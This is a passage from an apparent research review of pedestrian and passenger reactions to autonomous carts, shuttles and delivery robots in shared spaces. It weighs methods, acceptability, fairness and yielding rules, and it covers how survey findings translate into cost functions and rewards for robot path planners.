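Hasegawa and Iryo (2018) directly tested virtual reality with a personal mobility vehicle in *Validation on Virtual Reality Focused on Pedestrian Perception against Personal Mobility Vehicles*. Thirty-two people played a pedestrian as the vehicle approached them, both in a simulation and in a real space. Participants judged its distance and rated how safe and comfortable they felt.

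The simulation gave valid results for both distance and feelings when the vehicle came from the front, but only for distance when it came from the side and only for feelings when it came from behind. A simulation may therefore be useful for measuring how uneasy people feel with a cart behind them, but less useful for measuring how far away they think it is. This lends some support to the Singapore experiment in which pedestrians felt safer when e-scooters overtook them at lower speeds, since that experiment measured feelings about a vehicle coming from behind.

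Less controlled comparisons are harder to interpret. *Designing Interactions With Shared AVs in Complex Urban Mobility Scenarios* (2024) reports that people who met an autonomous vehicle in a virtual pedestrian area liked a strong visual signal. Some experts who had explored the same situation with a prototyping toolkit had advised caution about strong alerts. The difference might come from the method or from the people, because experts and ordinary participants may want different things.

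Hulse describes a 2018 Canadian experiment that compared virtual reality with a written survey. Its researchers argued that virtual reality, the more realistic method, revealed a preference for autonomous vehicles over human-driven ones. Hulse points out that pedestrians had priority in the autonomous scene but would have been jaywalking in the human-driven one, so participants may have preferred having priority rather than the autonomous vehicles themselves.

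None of these comparisons included drawings, so the evidence about sketches is indirect. Groups seem to rank options in the same order on film as they do live, and a clear sketch might produce the same ranking too. But a sketch is unlikely to predict reactions to distance or speed better than film does, because it doesn't show the cart moving. The Waterloo drawings also showed everything from above, whereas Woods and colleagues included shots from the seated person's point of view, which they thought gave viewers a more realistic sense of space.

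### Driverless pods in Greenwich

Field studies show whether people in general behave as survey answers would suggest, but not what the people observed would have said about a drawing. For the GATEway project, Hulse combined a survey of 267 people who lived or worked in the London borough of Greenwich with observations of 330 encounters between members of the public and driverless pods.

In the survey before the trial, people thought pedestrians would be in about as much danger around autonomous vehicles as around human-driven ones. But pedestrians seemed less careful around the pod than around ordinary vehicles. At a crossing point without markings or signals, 89% of the 66 people observed didn't wait for the pod to pass, compared with 60–65% in studies Hulse cites of ordinary vehicles at such places.

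This doesn't necessarily mean people were reckless. Of the 66, 27 set off while the pod was approaching but walked around behind it. Hulse classed setting off with the pod 10 metres away or less as unsafe, and 74% of those who didn't wait started that close. But this figure includes the people who went behind the pod, for whom a short gap matters much less. Among the 32 who crossed in front, 53% started that close. At the pods' speed, a pod 10 metres away would reach them in about 2.4 seconds, slightly less than an average adult needs to cross the lane.

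When a pod came up behind people, 73% moved over. This is close to the Waterloo survey, where pedestrians chose to clear the cart's path in about 80% of their answers. But the agreement may be partly coincidence, because respondents could see in the Waterloo drawing that a cart was behind them, while Hulse thinks some people in Greenwich didn't notice the quiet electric pod. When the pod came from the front, where people could see it, 95% moved over.

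The observations also showed behaviour that the Waterloo question left out. People in groups were less likely to move over than people walking alone, but the drawing had only one person in front of the cart. Slowing down wasn't an option in the survey, but 44% of people did so when a pod came from behind. Hulse suggests they may have been trying to learn how the pod behaved.

### Shuttles in Denmark

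Waterloo respondents generally felt safe when a cart stopped or followed. Reports from Danish shuttle trials show that these behaviours can look very different in practice. *Automated shuttles and 'negotiation in motion'* (Villadsen, Lanng and Hougaard, 2023) combines observations and more than 200 short interviews from three trials that ran between 2018 and 2021. The trials took place on a university campus, on a suburban path and in a hospital lobby, where a shuttle drove 350 metres indoors at no more than 3.6 km/h. The lobby is probably the most similar of the three to an airport terminal.

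Patients queuing at a hatch in the lobby stood slightly over the line marking the shuttle's lane. The shuttle had room to pass but stopped several metres away. The patients didn't seem to realise it was waiting for them, so the attendant on board had to ring a bell. Waterloo respondents, by contrast, were told what the cart was doing.

A shuttle that followed a pedestrian could be just as puzzling. One pedestrian on the campus found it strange that the shuttle stayed behind instead of overtaking, although some Waterloo passengers had said that following bothers no one. The shuttles drove on a programmed track and couldn't steer around a slow walker unless the attendant took over.

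Stopping can also be dangerous for passengers. An attendant in the hospital said that people fall over inside the shuttle when it stops suddenly, as it did when staff walked too close. Waterloo respondents rated stopping as the safest response to a crossing pedestrian, but the sketch couldn't show whether the stop was gentle or sudden enough to make passengers fall.

Villadsen and colleagues argue that immature technology only partly explains these problems. Pedestrians, cyclists and drivers constantly adjust to one another, guessing what the others want and showing what they will do themselves. The shuttles could detect where people were but couldn't take part in this negotiation. Sometimes an unsure pedestrian stopped near a shuttle, making it stop too, and each waited for the other.

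The argument is persuasive for those shuttles, but less persuasive for future carts in general. A vehicle that can leave a fixed track and pass closer to a queue would avoid some of these stops without having to interpret the behaviour of the people queuing. On the campus, attendants switched to manual control because of an obstacle at least 1,718 times in 1,740 hours, or about once an hour, mostly for badly parked cars and roadworks, which have little to do with social negotiation.

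### Warning people who aren't paying attention

Survey respondents give a drawing their full attention, whereas people in a terminal may be looking at their phones. In *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (Del Re, Certad and colleagues, 2025), ten people answered trivia questions on a phone while walking around a campus in Linz, Austria. Their route repeatedly crossed the fixed track of a small remote-controlled robot, which stood in for an autonomous vehicle. At each crossing, the robot sounded a warning, the phone displayed one, both did, or neither did.

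People usually crossed in front of the robot, even with a warning. They stopped to let it pass in 3% of encounters without a warning and 18% with one. The 18% excludes encounters in which people wearing headphones got a warning only from the robot, because participants said they had trouble hearing it. Including them gives almost the same rate, 17 stops in 97 encounters.

Crossing in front of the robot wasn't always dangerous. The time between a walker leaving the robot's path and the robot reaching the same spot averaged 2.97 seconds without a warning and 3.41 seconds with one. This difference was not statistically significant overall, but it was among people wearing headphones. All the warnings in that comparison included a message on the phone the walker was already looking at, so the finding is of little use for carts that can't send messages to strangers' phones.

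With only ten participants, a few cautious people could account for most of the stops. Del Re and colleagues say that some participants consistently stopped for the robot while others ignored its path, whether or not they were warned. People may also take a small robot less seriously than a loaded cart. Even so, the experiment raises doubts about using the Waterloo safety ratings to predict whether people would notice a signal or change what they were doing.

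### Giving way to robots in Seoul

Some Waterloo passengers said a cart shouldn't rely on people to get out of its way, but delivery robots in two districts of Seoul do. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), Cheon and Shin spent over 120 hours following these robots on foot and talking to people along their routes. Pedestrians typically stepped aside, slowed down or changed direction, while the robot kept going. If someone was in its way, the robot honked or played a recorded request to be let past.

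Cheon and Shin call this "robot privilege", an unspoken expectation that people, rather than robots, will yield. They noticed that the robots used their horns and voices almost exclusively on people. When a dog, a sign or another robot was in the way, the robots silently went around it.

Human operators, usually dressed to blend in with the crowd, followed the robots and could take control when something went wrong. The robots were also only about knee-high. People might readily step aside for a robot that small but feel quite differently about a cart that could knock them down.

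The fieldwork shows that people can comply in practice with a rule that survey respondents reject, so a company that only counted how often its robots got through would see no problem.

### Why stepping aside doesn't show approval

People keep clear of vehicles for many reasons, but an observer with a checklist would record similar behaviour in each case. Waterloo respondents mentioned both unease and courtesy as reasons for stepping aside. A cyclist in one of the Danish trials kept well ahead of the shuttle after overtaking because pulling in too soon would make it brake hard. Someone in Seoul may have moved because a horn startled them.

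Hulse did not interview the people she observed, but she could compare their behaviour with and without pods. When there were no pods, 54% of people walked in the middle of the path or spread out across it. When a pod approached, most moved towards the open side. She infers that many were uncomfortable and wanted more distance. This is plausible, but people also move over for a bicycle they aren't afraid of.

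Staying in a cart's way is just as ambiguous. Someone who doesn't move aside may object to the cart, trust it completely or not know it is there. One young man in Greenwich deliberately stayed in front of a pod and made it follow him slowly, then swore at it and let it through. Before he swore, an observer could have thought he hadn't heard it.

Suppose a company adds a loud horn to its carts and the share of people who step aside rises from 73% to 95%. The carts will move faster and video of the terminal will show fewer blocked paths, but the video could look the same whether people appreciate the warning or hate the horn. Counting how many people step aside also can't settle whether the arrangement is fair to them.

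The best remedy is to ask people about their movements soon after they have encountered a robot. In an earlier paper on their method, *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2025), Cheon and Shin recommend working in teams, so one researcher can interview a person who has just met the robot while the others keep following it. This links what someone did to what they thought about it, which separate surveys and observations can't do. But it still misses anyone who now takes another route to avoid the robots.

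### How habits change

Regular encounters with a driverless vehicle can change people's behaviour in opposite directions.

Some people become more accommodating. An attendant on the Danish campus said that contractors who often visited drove less aggressively over time, because they had learned that a stopped shuttle took a while to start again. In Seoul, a cargo driver told Cheon and Shin that he moved his cart aside at lunchtime, when he knew two robots would be coming.

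Others become bolder. Hospital staff in Denmark walked around as if the shuttle weren't there. On the suburban path, some children stepped out in front of shuttles to tease the attendants, knowing the shuttles would stop. One attendant remarked that nobody would do this with a city bus, and worried about what would happen if the system failed.

Attitudes to automated vehicles may improve with exposure, but surveys from the Greenwich trial provide only limited evidence of this. *Perceptions of, and behaviours around, driverless vehicles* (Hulse, Xie and Galea, 2018) reports that 43% of people had a positive attitude before the trial, compared with 84% during it, but the two surveys had different respondents. The first had 916 respondents from the general public. The second had 65, of whom 57 had ridden in a pod and only seven had met one as pedestrians. People who choose to ride in a driverless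 pod probably liked the idea already.

A person's opinion of the robots can change within a day. Cheon and Shin saw office workers treat them as a nuisance on the way to lunch, then find them endearing on the way back, sometimes patting them. People answer online surveys when no cart is delaying them, so their answers may be closer to the reactions of workers returning from lunch.

### What drawings are good for

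Drawings are most useful for ranking options that differ clearly. The Waterloo respondents preferred a cart that stops to one that swerves at full speed, and they would probably prefer it with real carts too, since groups ranked approach directions and speeds in much the same order whether they saw them on film or live. The size of the gap, 1.8 points in the drawings, is less certain because it could grow if a real swerve is more frightening than a drawn one, or shrink if the real stop is abrupt.

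In a survey that uses drawings, researchers can also ask people why they prefer something. Someone who only watched the pods in Greenwich could not have learned that a pedestrian moved because she thought the pod had the right of way.

A company can't use answers to drawings to decide when a cart should start to slow down, how much space it should leave or how early it should sound a chime. Even films of a real robot produced distances two to three times those in the live trial. Drawings are also a poor measure of fear. A respondent may correctly predict that a cart behind her would make her anxious, but her rating of 2 out of 5 for a sketch can't show how anxious a real cart would make her.

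Options that rank close together also need a live trial, because details missing from the drawing could reverse their order. Following a crowd scored only 0.6 points higher than asking it to make way. In a sketch, a cart following two metres behind people would look almost the same as one following half a metre behind, but people might prefer a polite chime asking them to move over being followed that closely.

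## When is such a vehicle socially acceptable, and to whom?

People can feel safe near a cart and still resent it. Imagine a shop assistant who walks through an airport terminal to work every day. The carts pass her slowly and at a good distance, she is sure they would stop for her, and she steps aside when one comes up behind her. But she thinks they shouldn't be there, because most of the riders are paying to avoid a short walk while everyone else makes way. A traveller in the same terminal is afraid of the carts but approves of them, because his father couldn't reach the gate without one.

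| Term | Question | Shop assistant | Nervous traveller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived safety | Do I feel safe near it? | Yes | No |
| Trust | Would I rely on it to stop for me? | Yes | No |
| Acceptance | Do I use it, or at least put up with it? | Puts up with it | Puts up with it |
| Social acceptability | Are its presence and behaviour tolerable and appropriate? | No | Yes |

Researchers don't all use the last two terms this way. Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues, in *Instrument for the assessment of road user automated vehicle acceptance*, quote a definition by Schade and Schlag in which acceptability is a judgement people make before a technology arrives, and acceptance is their attitude and behaviour afterwards. By that definition, the Waterloo survey could only measure acceptability, because its respondents were judging a cart they had never encountered.

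Philosophers also distinguish what people accept from what is morally justified. In *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, Taebi (2016) uses shared nuclear waste repositories as the main example of this distinction. Taebi argues that policymakers need both studies of public opinion and ethical analysis, because the former miss some morally relevant features of a risk and the latter usually leaves out the opinions of the people affected. A survey could measure how many people share the shop assistant's objection, but it could not establish whether the objection is morally justified.

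*Social Acceptance of Automated Driving*, by Fleischer, Schippl and colleagues, defines social acceptance as a favourable response from a group, such as a local community, together with a reasonable expectation that people will openly or tacitly approve of how the technology becomes established. Tacit approval is hard to identify in a terminal, because a shop assistant who steps aside every day without complaining appears to approve whether or not they do.

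### People who never chose the cart

Most research on technology acceptance is about users. For example, Nordhoff and colleagues cite Adell's definition of acceptance as the degree to which a person intends to use a system and, once it is available, makes it part of their driving. By this definition, a pedestrian can't accept a cart even if she likes it.

*A Theoretical and Empirical Reflection on Technology Acceptance Models* (Abrams, Dautzenberg and colleagues, 2021) makes this objection about delivery robots, which people meet on the street without planning to use them. It proposes a separate concept, existence acceptance, for people who merely share a space with a robot.

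Pedestrians bear the risk and discomfort of the cart without getting a ride in return, and they may have to avoid the terminal to avoid the cart. Passengers do get a ride and can usually decline it, although those who can't walk to the gate have little choice either.

Passengers' and pedestrians' ratings are hard to average. Suppose a cart carries four passengers past 100 pedestrians. The passengers rate its behaviour 6 out of 7 and the pedestrians rate it 3, where 4 is neutral.

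| How the ratings are weighted | Average |
| --- | --- |
| Each role counts equally | 4.5 |
| Each person counts equally | 3.1 |
| Each second near the cart counts equally (240 per passenger, 5 per pedestrian) | 5.0 |

With the same ratings, the cart is acceptable under two of these methods and unacceptable under the other. Statistics can't determine which weights are right, because the choice depends on how much a burden matters when the person bearing it didn't agree to it. Fleischer and colleagues say that collective acceptance can't simply be an average of individual acceptance. Researchers should at least report passengers and pedestrians separately, as Golchoubian and colleagues did for many of their results.

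Real passengers also select themselves, since people who dislike the cart don't board it. The Waterloo researchers avoided this by assigning roles at random, so their "passengers" probably included people who would never ride in a driverless cart. A survey of actual riders would probably give higher ratings and make the gap between passengers and pedestrians look larger.

### Asking bystanders

The most direct measure of existence acceptance is the question "Would you accept autonomous cleaning robots in your city?" In *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026) asked this of 176 people in Germany and 169 in Japan, after showing them a picture of a cleaning robot about a metre long and describing an encounter with it. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely).

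Participants in Japan felt clearly more physically threatened by the robot than those in Germany, with average ratings of 3.27 and 2.52, but were almost as willing to accept it. Average acceptance was 5.44 in Japan and 5.74 in Germany, a difference that was only just significant (p = 0.045). However, nearly all the ratings that differed significantly were closer to the middle of the scale in Japan, so participants there may simply have avoided extreme answers.

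Trust and social norms were the strongest positive predictors of acceptance in both countries. Zeng and colleagues used software to infer which factors influence which, but they configured it to treat acceptance only as an effect. The analysis therefore couldn't have shown that accepting robots makes people quicker to trust them.

One question can't show what people would do if they didn't accept a vehicle. Harkin, in *Acceptance of Vulnerable Road Users towards Automated Vehicles in Urban Traffic*, a 2026 dissertation at TU Dresden, covers this for self-driving cars. After holding focus groups, Harkin surveyed pedestrians and then regular cyclists about their attitudes and three intentions: to cross in front of the cars, to avoid them and to sabotage them. The surveys tested whether three kinds of expectations predicted the answers:

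- how a direct encounter would go, including whether the car would be safe, reliable and easy to understand
- how such cars would generally treat other people in traffic
- what they would do to society, including the environment, privacy and traffic flow

The pedestrian survey, *Acceptance towards automated vehicles in urban traffic* (2025), had 1,995 respondents in Munich. Expectations about direct encounters mattered most, and the survey's measures predicted every outcome well except the intention to sabotage self-driving cars. Among the cyclists, this intention was more closely linked to worries about the environment, privacy and how the cars behave in general than to expectations about direct encounters. In the focus groups, cyclists had discussed sabotage as a statement against cars in cities.

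People who say they might sabotage a car may never do it, and carts don't provoke the same arguments about traffic and pollution. But the shop assistant's objection is similar, because she would still think a cart shouldn't be there even if it braked earlier and kept further away from her.

Hishikawa, Iryo and Hasegawa (2019) studied vehicles more like a cart in *Impact of Personal Mobility Vehicle Types on Perception of Risks by Pedestrians*. To find out whether pedestrians would accept sharing space with personal mobility vehicles, they asked in a Japanese questionnaire how risky various types seemed. Pedestrians saw vehicles with a seated rider as less risky than those with a standing one. Their answers also varied with age, sex, walking habits and knowledge of the vehicles. The preference for seated riders is mildly encouraging for carts, whose passengers sit, although a cart is much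 larger than a one-person vehicle. But perceived risk is only part of acceptability, since the shop assistant would have rated the risk as low.

### What Pittsburgh's pedestrians and cyclists thought

The survey results in *Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bedekar, 2025) appear to show the attitudes of Pittsburgh pedestrians and cyclists in 2019. Bedekar describes a 2021 survey of more than 1,200 people by the city's transport department, but the paper's tables contain only 787 answers, and the age groups match a survey of 795 people by Bike Pittsburgh (BikePGH), a local group that represents cyclists and pedestrians. BikePGH's record for the dataset, *Autonomous Vehicle Survey of Bicyclists and Pedestrians in Pittsburgh*, lists only that survey, from 2019, and an earlier one from 2017 with 1,119 responses.

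Respondents rated the safety of autonomous vehicles from 1 to 5. The average was 4.09 among people aged 18 to 24, a group of only 33 people. It was lowest among those aged 55 to 64, at 3.49, and slightly higher among those 65 and over, at 3.65. Ratings varied more with familiarity with the technology than with age. Among people with a car, the average was 4.02 for those extremely familiar with it and 2.83 for those not familiar at all. People who like the technology may read more about it, so this doesn't show that information makes people feel safer.

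The original report, Bike Pittsburgh's *AV Survey Results 2019* (2019), is more informative about acceptability. Respondents felt safer sharing the road with autonomous vehicles than with human drivers, and about 70% approved of companies using Pittsburgh as a testing ground. But 37% said their opinion had worsened after an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. In their comments, many of them blamed Uber and its handling of the death rather than the technology. Respondents overwhelmingly wanted companies to report incidents to the authorities, and one wrote that the companies "operate at the convenience of the citizens/city".

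So respondents could consider the vehicles safer than human drivers and still distrust the companies that ran them. Asking only how safe a cart feels wouldn't reveal this distrust, so researchers should also ask about the operator. But nearly half the respondents said they were members of Bike Pittsburgh, so the percentages don't describe the city's population.

*Sharing the road with autonomous vehicles*, an analysis of the same survey's written answers, found that following traffic rules was one of the main things people liked about the vehicles. A cart in a terminal has no official rules to follow, so it can't win approval this way unless the airport makes some and tells people about them.

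### Comfortable near the vehicle, but not here

In *Perceived Safety and Comfort of Pedestrian Interactions with Self-driving Vehicles* (Gill, Bigazzi and colleagues, 2023), 1,133 people in British Columbia watched and rated eight video clips of vehicles and pedestrians meeting at crosswalks. The researchers told them that four of the vehicles, chosen at random, were self-driving, but human drivers operated all eight. Any consistent difference in the ratings must therefore come from what people believed about the driver.

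The researchers expressed each person's bias as the extra time between pedestrian and vehicle that would change their ratings by the same amount. About 41% were biased against self-driving vehicles, 34% in favour of them, and 25% had a bias equivalent to less than a second.

Respondents were split almost evenly on allowing self-driving vehicles on public roads, but large majorities wanted to keep them out of places dominated by pedestrians, such as areas near schools, and wanted a human "driver" on board. Evidently, many people who are comfortable with a self-driving car at a crosswalk don't want one where they walk. These results may not fully apply to golf carts in a terminal, because respondents were thinking of cars and of places like school streets. Even so, a company shouldn't treat good comfort ratings as permission to operate among pedestrians.

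Gill and colleagues also recommend that self-driving vehicles leave 3.7 seconds more than human drivers typically do at crosswalks, enough to offset the bias of 85% of the population rather than only that of the average person. A cart at its full speed of 9.5 mph travels almost 16 metres in 3.7 seconds. It could rarely leave that much extra room in a busy terminal, so it would have to slow down or leave more people uncomfortable.

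### Fairness and safety

In the Irish survey by Fox and colleagues, people rated how dangerous and how fair they found six shared road spaces, on separate scales from 1 to 7. None of the spaces involved a self-driving vehicle, but the results show that researchers can measure fairness and safety separately.

In one scene, pedestrians had to cross a cycle lane to reach a bus stop. Some participants saw the scene unaltered, while others saw it with a ramp, a pedestrian crossing and a sign telling cyclists that they were legally required to yield or face a €40 fine. Pedestrians rated the altered scene as fairer but also more dangerous. Fox and colleagues suggest that the warning drew attention to the hazard. A crossing sign that didn't mention the fine made the scene seem fairer but no more dangerous.

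An airport could have the same problem. A notice saying "Carts must give way to you" would tell travellers they have priority, but also remind them that a cart might hit them. Someone who measured only perceived safety would probably remove the notice.

The two groups' interests conflicted at a roundabout. A design with separate cycle lanes and clear crossings seemed safer and fairer to pedestrians and cyclists than an ordinary roundabout, but more dangerous and less fair to drivers. Participants also thought that more drivers would yield with the new design (6.4 out of 10, compared with 3.7 at the ordinary roundabout). Fox and colleagues suggest that drivers may see roundabouts as places where they have priority, and so feel that they lose something under the new design. Cart passengers might feel the same about a strict rule to yield if they were used to human drivers who honked to get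 through.

Such clashes were not typical. Putting bollards beside a cycle lane and removing parked cars near a crossing tended to make places seem safer and fairer to drivers as well as to cyclists or pedestrians. An airport could look for similar changes, such as moving a display stand that hides carts from view, before deciding whose interests should come first.

### Who is missing from the samples?

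This research leaves out many of the people a cart affects most. The Waterloo respondents worried most about children, but all of them were adults. Bedekar's data include only one person under 18.

The samples also include few older people. Only 10 of Zeng and colleagues' 345 participants were 75 or over, and Fox and colleagues say their sample had too few people over 75. The Tokyo experiments on mobility scooters began with ten men in their twenties.

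A survey based on drawings excludes most blind people, who are also the people most disadvantaged by a quiet cart that signals its path with lights. Wheelchair users can take part, but the Waterloo options for pedestrians assume that a person can easily move left or right, which a wheelchair user may not be able to do in a narrow gap.

Fox and colleagues tried harder than most to include disabled people. They recruited an extra 100 through disability organisations and adapted the survey for screen readers. Even so, 39% of those who agreed to take part didn't finish, compared with about 10% in the main sample, and some people couldn't use the survey at all. Across both samples, people with visual or mobility impairments worried more about getting around than people without disabilities (3.90 against 3.07 out of 7). But they didn't rate the pictured places as significantly more dangerous, possibly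 because the people with the greatest difficulties had dropped out.

People in the missing groups may have the same concerns as everyone else, but the evidence is mixed. In Harkin's *How do vulnerable road users evaluate automated vehicles in urban traffic?* (2024), one focus group of older adults and one of people with walking disabilities had concerns and expectations much like those of the pedestrians, cyclists and e-scooter riders. But Gill and colleagues found that people with less access to cars were keener to keep self-driving vehicles out of pedestrian areas, and that older people were less likely to support shared self-driving vehicles.

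The Waterloo survey also included nobody from countries that drive on the left. Zeng and colleagues' Japanese participants and Fox and colleagues' Irish ones live in such countries, but neither group was asked which side a cart should pass on. Reversing the North American answers for Japan or Ireland would therefore be a guess.

### What the law already requires

In some countries, the law already determines who gives way when small vehicles share a pavement with pedestrians. In the United Kingdom, mobility scooters and powered wheelchairs may go no faster than 4 mph on the pavement, and their drivers must make way for other people, according to the government's *Using mobility scooters and powered wheelchairs*. In Japan, certain small motorised vehicles, including e-scooters, may use pavements only where signs allow it. Nara Prefectural Police instruct riders to yield to pedestrians, and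 Osaka Prefectural Police say the vehicle must be in its 6 km/h mode.

These rules were written for human drivers, and neither was written for a four-seat cart in a terminal. But both require yielding and limit speed to about 6 km/h, a brisk walking pace. The cart in the Waterloo survey can go more than twice as fast.

The British rule also doesn't give priority to the person with the greater need. Somebody who can't walk must make way for people who can, so a cart company could hardly claim priority just because some of its passengers have trouble walking.

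### Should a cart always yield?

The case for always yielding starts with the fact that pedestrians didn't choose to have the cart there and are the ones it would injure. Some can't hear it or get out of its way. If the cart yields to everyone, it doesn't have to identify these people, which it can't do reliably.

Some people also think that humans matter more than machines. In *More than just a Tool* (Chi, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2024), 12 employees of a Honda research institute walked through a virtual city with delivery robots, and half of them said afterwards that humans rank above robots. One talked of "valuing the human's time and energy more than the robot". This is a good reason for an empty cart to yield, but it is less convincing when the cart is carrying four people, because their time matters too.

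The usual objection is that such a cart would never get through a crowd. A rough calculation shows when this is true. It assumes that people are scattered at random and stand still. The cart is 1.2 metres wide, brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and needs half a metre free on each side and its stopping distance plus one metre free in front. The chance that this space is empty is e^−n, where n is the average number of people in a space that size.

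| Speed | Space needed | Chance it is empty, 1 person per 10 m² | Chance it is empty, 1 person per 2 m² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.5 mph | 12.1 m² | 30% | 0.2% |
| 4 mph | 4.0 m² | 67% | 14% |
| 2.5 mph | 2.9 m² | 75% | 24% |

The objection is right about a cart at full speed, which would have to brake most of the time even in a thin crowd, but it is much weaker at walking pace. The calculation also assumes that people are standing still. In a corridor most of them are walking, and a slow cart can follow a group going its way, as the Waterloo respondents preferred. A yielding cart gets stuck only when people stand across its path, for example in a queue for a gate.

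Another objection is that people would take advantage of a cart that always stops. A few participants in Harkin's focus groups could imagine exploiting the defensive driving of automated cars, and some Pittsburgh cyclists admitted that they often "test" how the cars respond to them. Each unnecessary stop delays the passengers, and a sudden one could make them fall. But a cart that sometimes didn't stop would discourage these people only by endangering everyone else, so slower driving and gentler braking are better remedies.

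The strongest argument for giving passengers priority is the time they lose. Following a slow walker for 100 metres delays each passenger by about 66 seconds compared with full speed, or 264 seconds in total for four passengers. Stepping aside might delay the walker by two seconds. Minimising total delay would mean she should always move, but it would also justify making more than 100 people step aside along those 100 metres. The total also leaves out fear and the risk of injury, and treats a delay that passengers accepted by boarding the same as one that the cart forces on a stranger. In Seoul, where delivery robots rely on people to make way, pedestrians bear such burdens without getting anything in return.

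A cart that yields can still ask for room. It could slow to walking pace, make the request and keep following if nobody moves. Pedestrians in the Waterloo survey found the request unexpected, but their other ratings of a cart that asked were not significantly worse than their ratings of one that just followed. Asking gets the cart past a queue of people who are willing to shuffle forward, while anyone who can't or doesn't want to move can stay where they are.

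If a cart regularly can't get through even after signaling people to move, the corridor is probably too crowded for it at that time of day. The airport could send the cart another way, or have staff take passengers who can't walk by wheelchair. Giving the cart priority would get it moving again, but it would make people who never agreed to share the corridor with it responsible for staying out of its way.

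## How do people's answers become rules for steering a cart?

A cart's path planner is the software that continually sets the cart's speed and direction. It works with quantities such as distances, times and probabilities, so an engineer has to turn a finding like "people feel safer when the cart slows down than when it swerves" into a formula before the planner can use it. There are three main ways to do this.

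A constraint forbids certain paths. For example, it might forbid the cart to move more than 20 cm sideways when someone is within 5 metres. The planner then discards every path that breaks this rule, however much time it would save. Constraints suit rules without exceptions, such as stopping for a child, provided the cart can recognise a child. They are less suited to the finding about swerving, because a cart behind a man who has stopped to read his phone would have to wait until he moved.

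A penalty makes the planner less likely to choose a path but doesn't rule it out. The planner adds up the penalties for each possible path and chooses the one with the lowest total, so the cart still swerves if the alternatives have higher totals.

Planners that learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning, use a reward. A program drives a simulated cart repeatedly, gaining points for arriving and losing them for things like sharp turns, and gradually settles on whatever behaviour earns the most points. Engineers can see the effect of changing a cost on the next drive, but after changing a reward they have to retrain the program and test it to find out what it has learned.

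### A small cost function

Suppose a cart is travelling down a corridor at 2 metres per second when a pedestrian starts to cross in front of it. The cart can brake, let her cross and carry on straight, or it can keep its speed and curve around behind her. The planner uses this formula:

cost = 2 × closeness + 1 × sideways + w × delay

Closeness is how far the smallest gap between cart and pedestrian falls short of 2 metres. Sideways is how many metres the cart moves off its line, and delay is in seconds. The weight w is the penalty for each second of delay. All the numbers here are made up.

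| | Slow down | Steer around her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest gap | 1.5 m | 1 m |
| Cost of closeness | 1 | 2 |
| Cost of moving sideways | 0 | 1 |
| Delay | 4 s | 0 s |
| Total if w = 0.25 | 2 | 3 |
| Total if w = 1 | 5 | 3 |

The cart slows down if w is 0.25 and swerves if w is 1, even though the pedestrian and the corridor are the same. The two paths have the same score when 1 + 4w = 3, so the cart's choice changes at w = 0.5.

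An engineer can't get w from the Waterloo survey. Respondents rated slowing down for a crossing pedestrian 0.8 points safer than steering around one, but they rated only how safe they felt, and the drawing didn't show how long either maneuver would take. They might have given the same ratings whether slowing down took 4 seconds or 40. Even if their ratings expressed an overall preference for slowing down, they would give only an upper limit on w, and that limit would depend on the delay respondents imagined. It would be 0.5 for a delay of 4 seconds and 0.05 for a delay of 40.

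The sizes of the rating gaps can't be used as weights either. People rated stopping 1.8 points higher than steering for a crossing adult, and 1.4 points higher for a child. A planner that used these numbers as penalties for steering would be more willing to steer around a child than around an adult. The ratings rank options within a single drawing, and the steering option differed between these two, because the cart slowed down as it steered around the child but not around the adult.

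To find w, researchers would have to vary the delay until people changed which path they preferred. If people were indifferent between the two paths when slowing down took 8 seconds, then 1 + 8w = 3, and w would be 0.25. Varying the gap and the sideways distance in the same way would show whether the other weights are right. Passengers would probably lose patience sooner than pedestrians, so someone would still have to decide whose answers to use.

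### Earlier robots that kept right

Roboticists have tried all three approaches, often using keeping right as the example. *COMPANION* (Kirby, Simmons and Forlizzi, 2009) represented personal space and keeping to one side of a hallway as constraints on a robot's route. *Social Robot Navigation* (Kirby, 2010) describes these as cost functions, which are not constraints in the strict sense, and explains how changing their relative weights changes the robot's behaviour.

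Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used rewards to teach a planner traffic rules. They trained one version with a reward for right-handed rules, one with a reward for left-handed rules and one with neither. The first two followed their own rules by a margin of about 85 to 15. The third preferred to pass on the right and also to overtake on the right, a mix of the two sets of rules that matches no country's traffic.

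The robotic wheelchair in Johnson and Kuipers (2018), *Socially-Aware Navigation Using Topological Maps and Social Norm Learning*, learned to keep right by observing pedestrians in university buildings. Its software divided each corridor lengthwise into strips, counted how often people walked in each one, and gave the less used strips a higher penalty. If 70 of 100 people walked in the right half, for instance, the left half would get a penalty of 70 and the right half 30. When the wheelchair followed the norms it had learned, the pedestrians around it also followed them more closely.

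This method needs no survey, but it records where people walk, not where they would want a much faster cart to drive. A cart that copied a walking habit unsuited to it could also reinforce that habit in the people nearby.

### The Waterloo planner

In *Uncertainty-Aware DRL for Autonomous Vehicle Crowd Navigation in Shared Space*, Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train a planner for a vehicle with a top speed of 15 km/h, about the same as the cart in their survey. They built the simulation from recordings of pedestrians and human-driven vehicles in a shared space at Bergedorf station in Hamburg. A separate program predicts where each pedestrian will be over the next three seconds and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The planner then chooses a speed and a change of direction every half-second.

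The vehicle gains 10 points for reaching its destination and loses 20 for hitting someone. If it comes within a metre of a pedestrian, it loses 20 × (1 − gap) points, where the gap is in metres, so it loses 10 points at half a metre. When no pedestrian is within a metre, it gains points for progress and loses them for turning sharply, reversing, or being where somebody is likely to walk.

The researchers also tried a penalty that depends on speed:

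penalty = 20 × (1 + speed / top speed) × (1 − gap)

At a gap of half a metre, the penalty is 10 points for a stationary vehicle and 20 for one at full speed. In a planner that made no predictions, adding the speed term cut collisions from 7% of test runs to 2%. But a vehicle that passes someone at full speed with a 20 cm gap loses 32 points, more than the penalty for hitting them, although a collision also ends the run and forfeits any further points. The researchers describe their final planner as not using the speed term.

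Few of the survey's five tentative norms appear in the planner.

| Norm from the survey | Is it in the planner? |
| --- | --- |
| Overtake a crowd on the left, pass an oncoming one on the right | No. The reward is the same on either side. |
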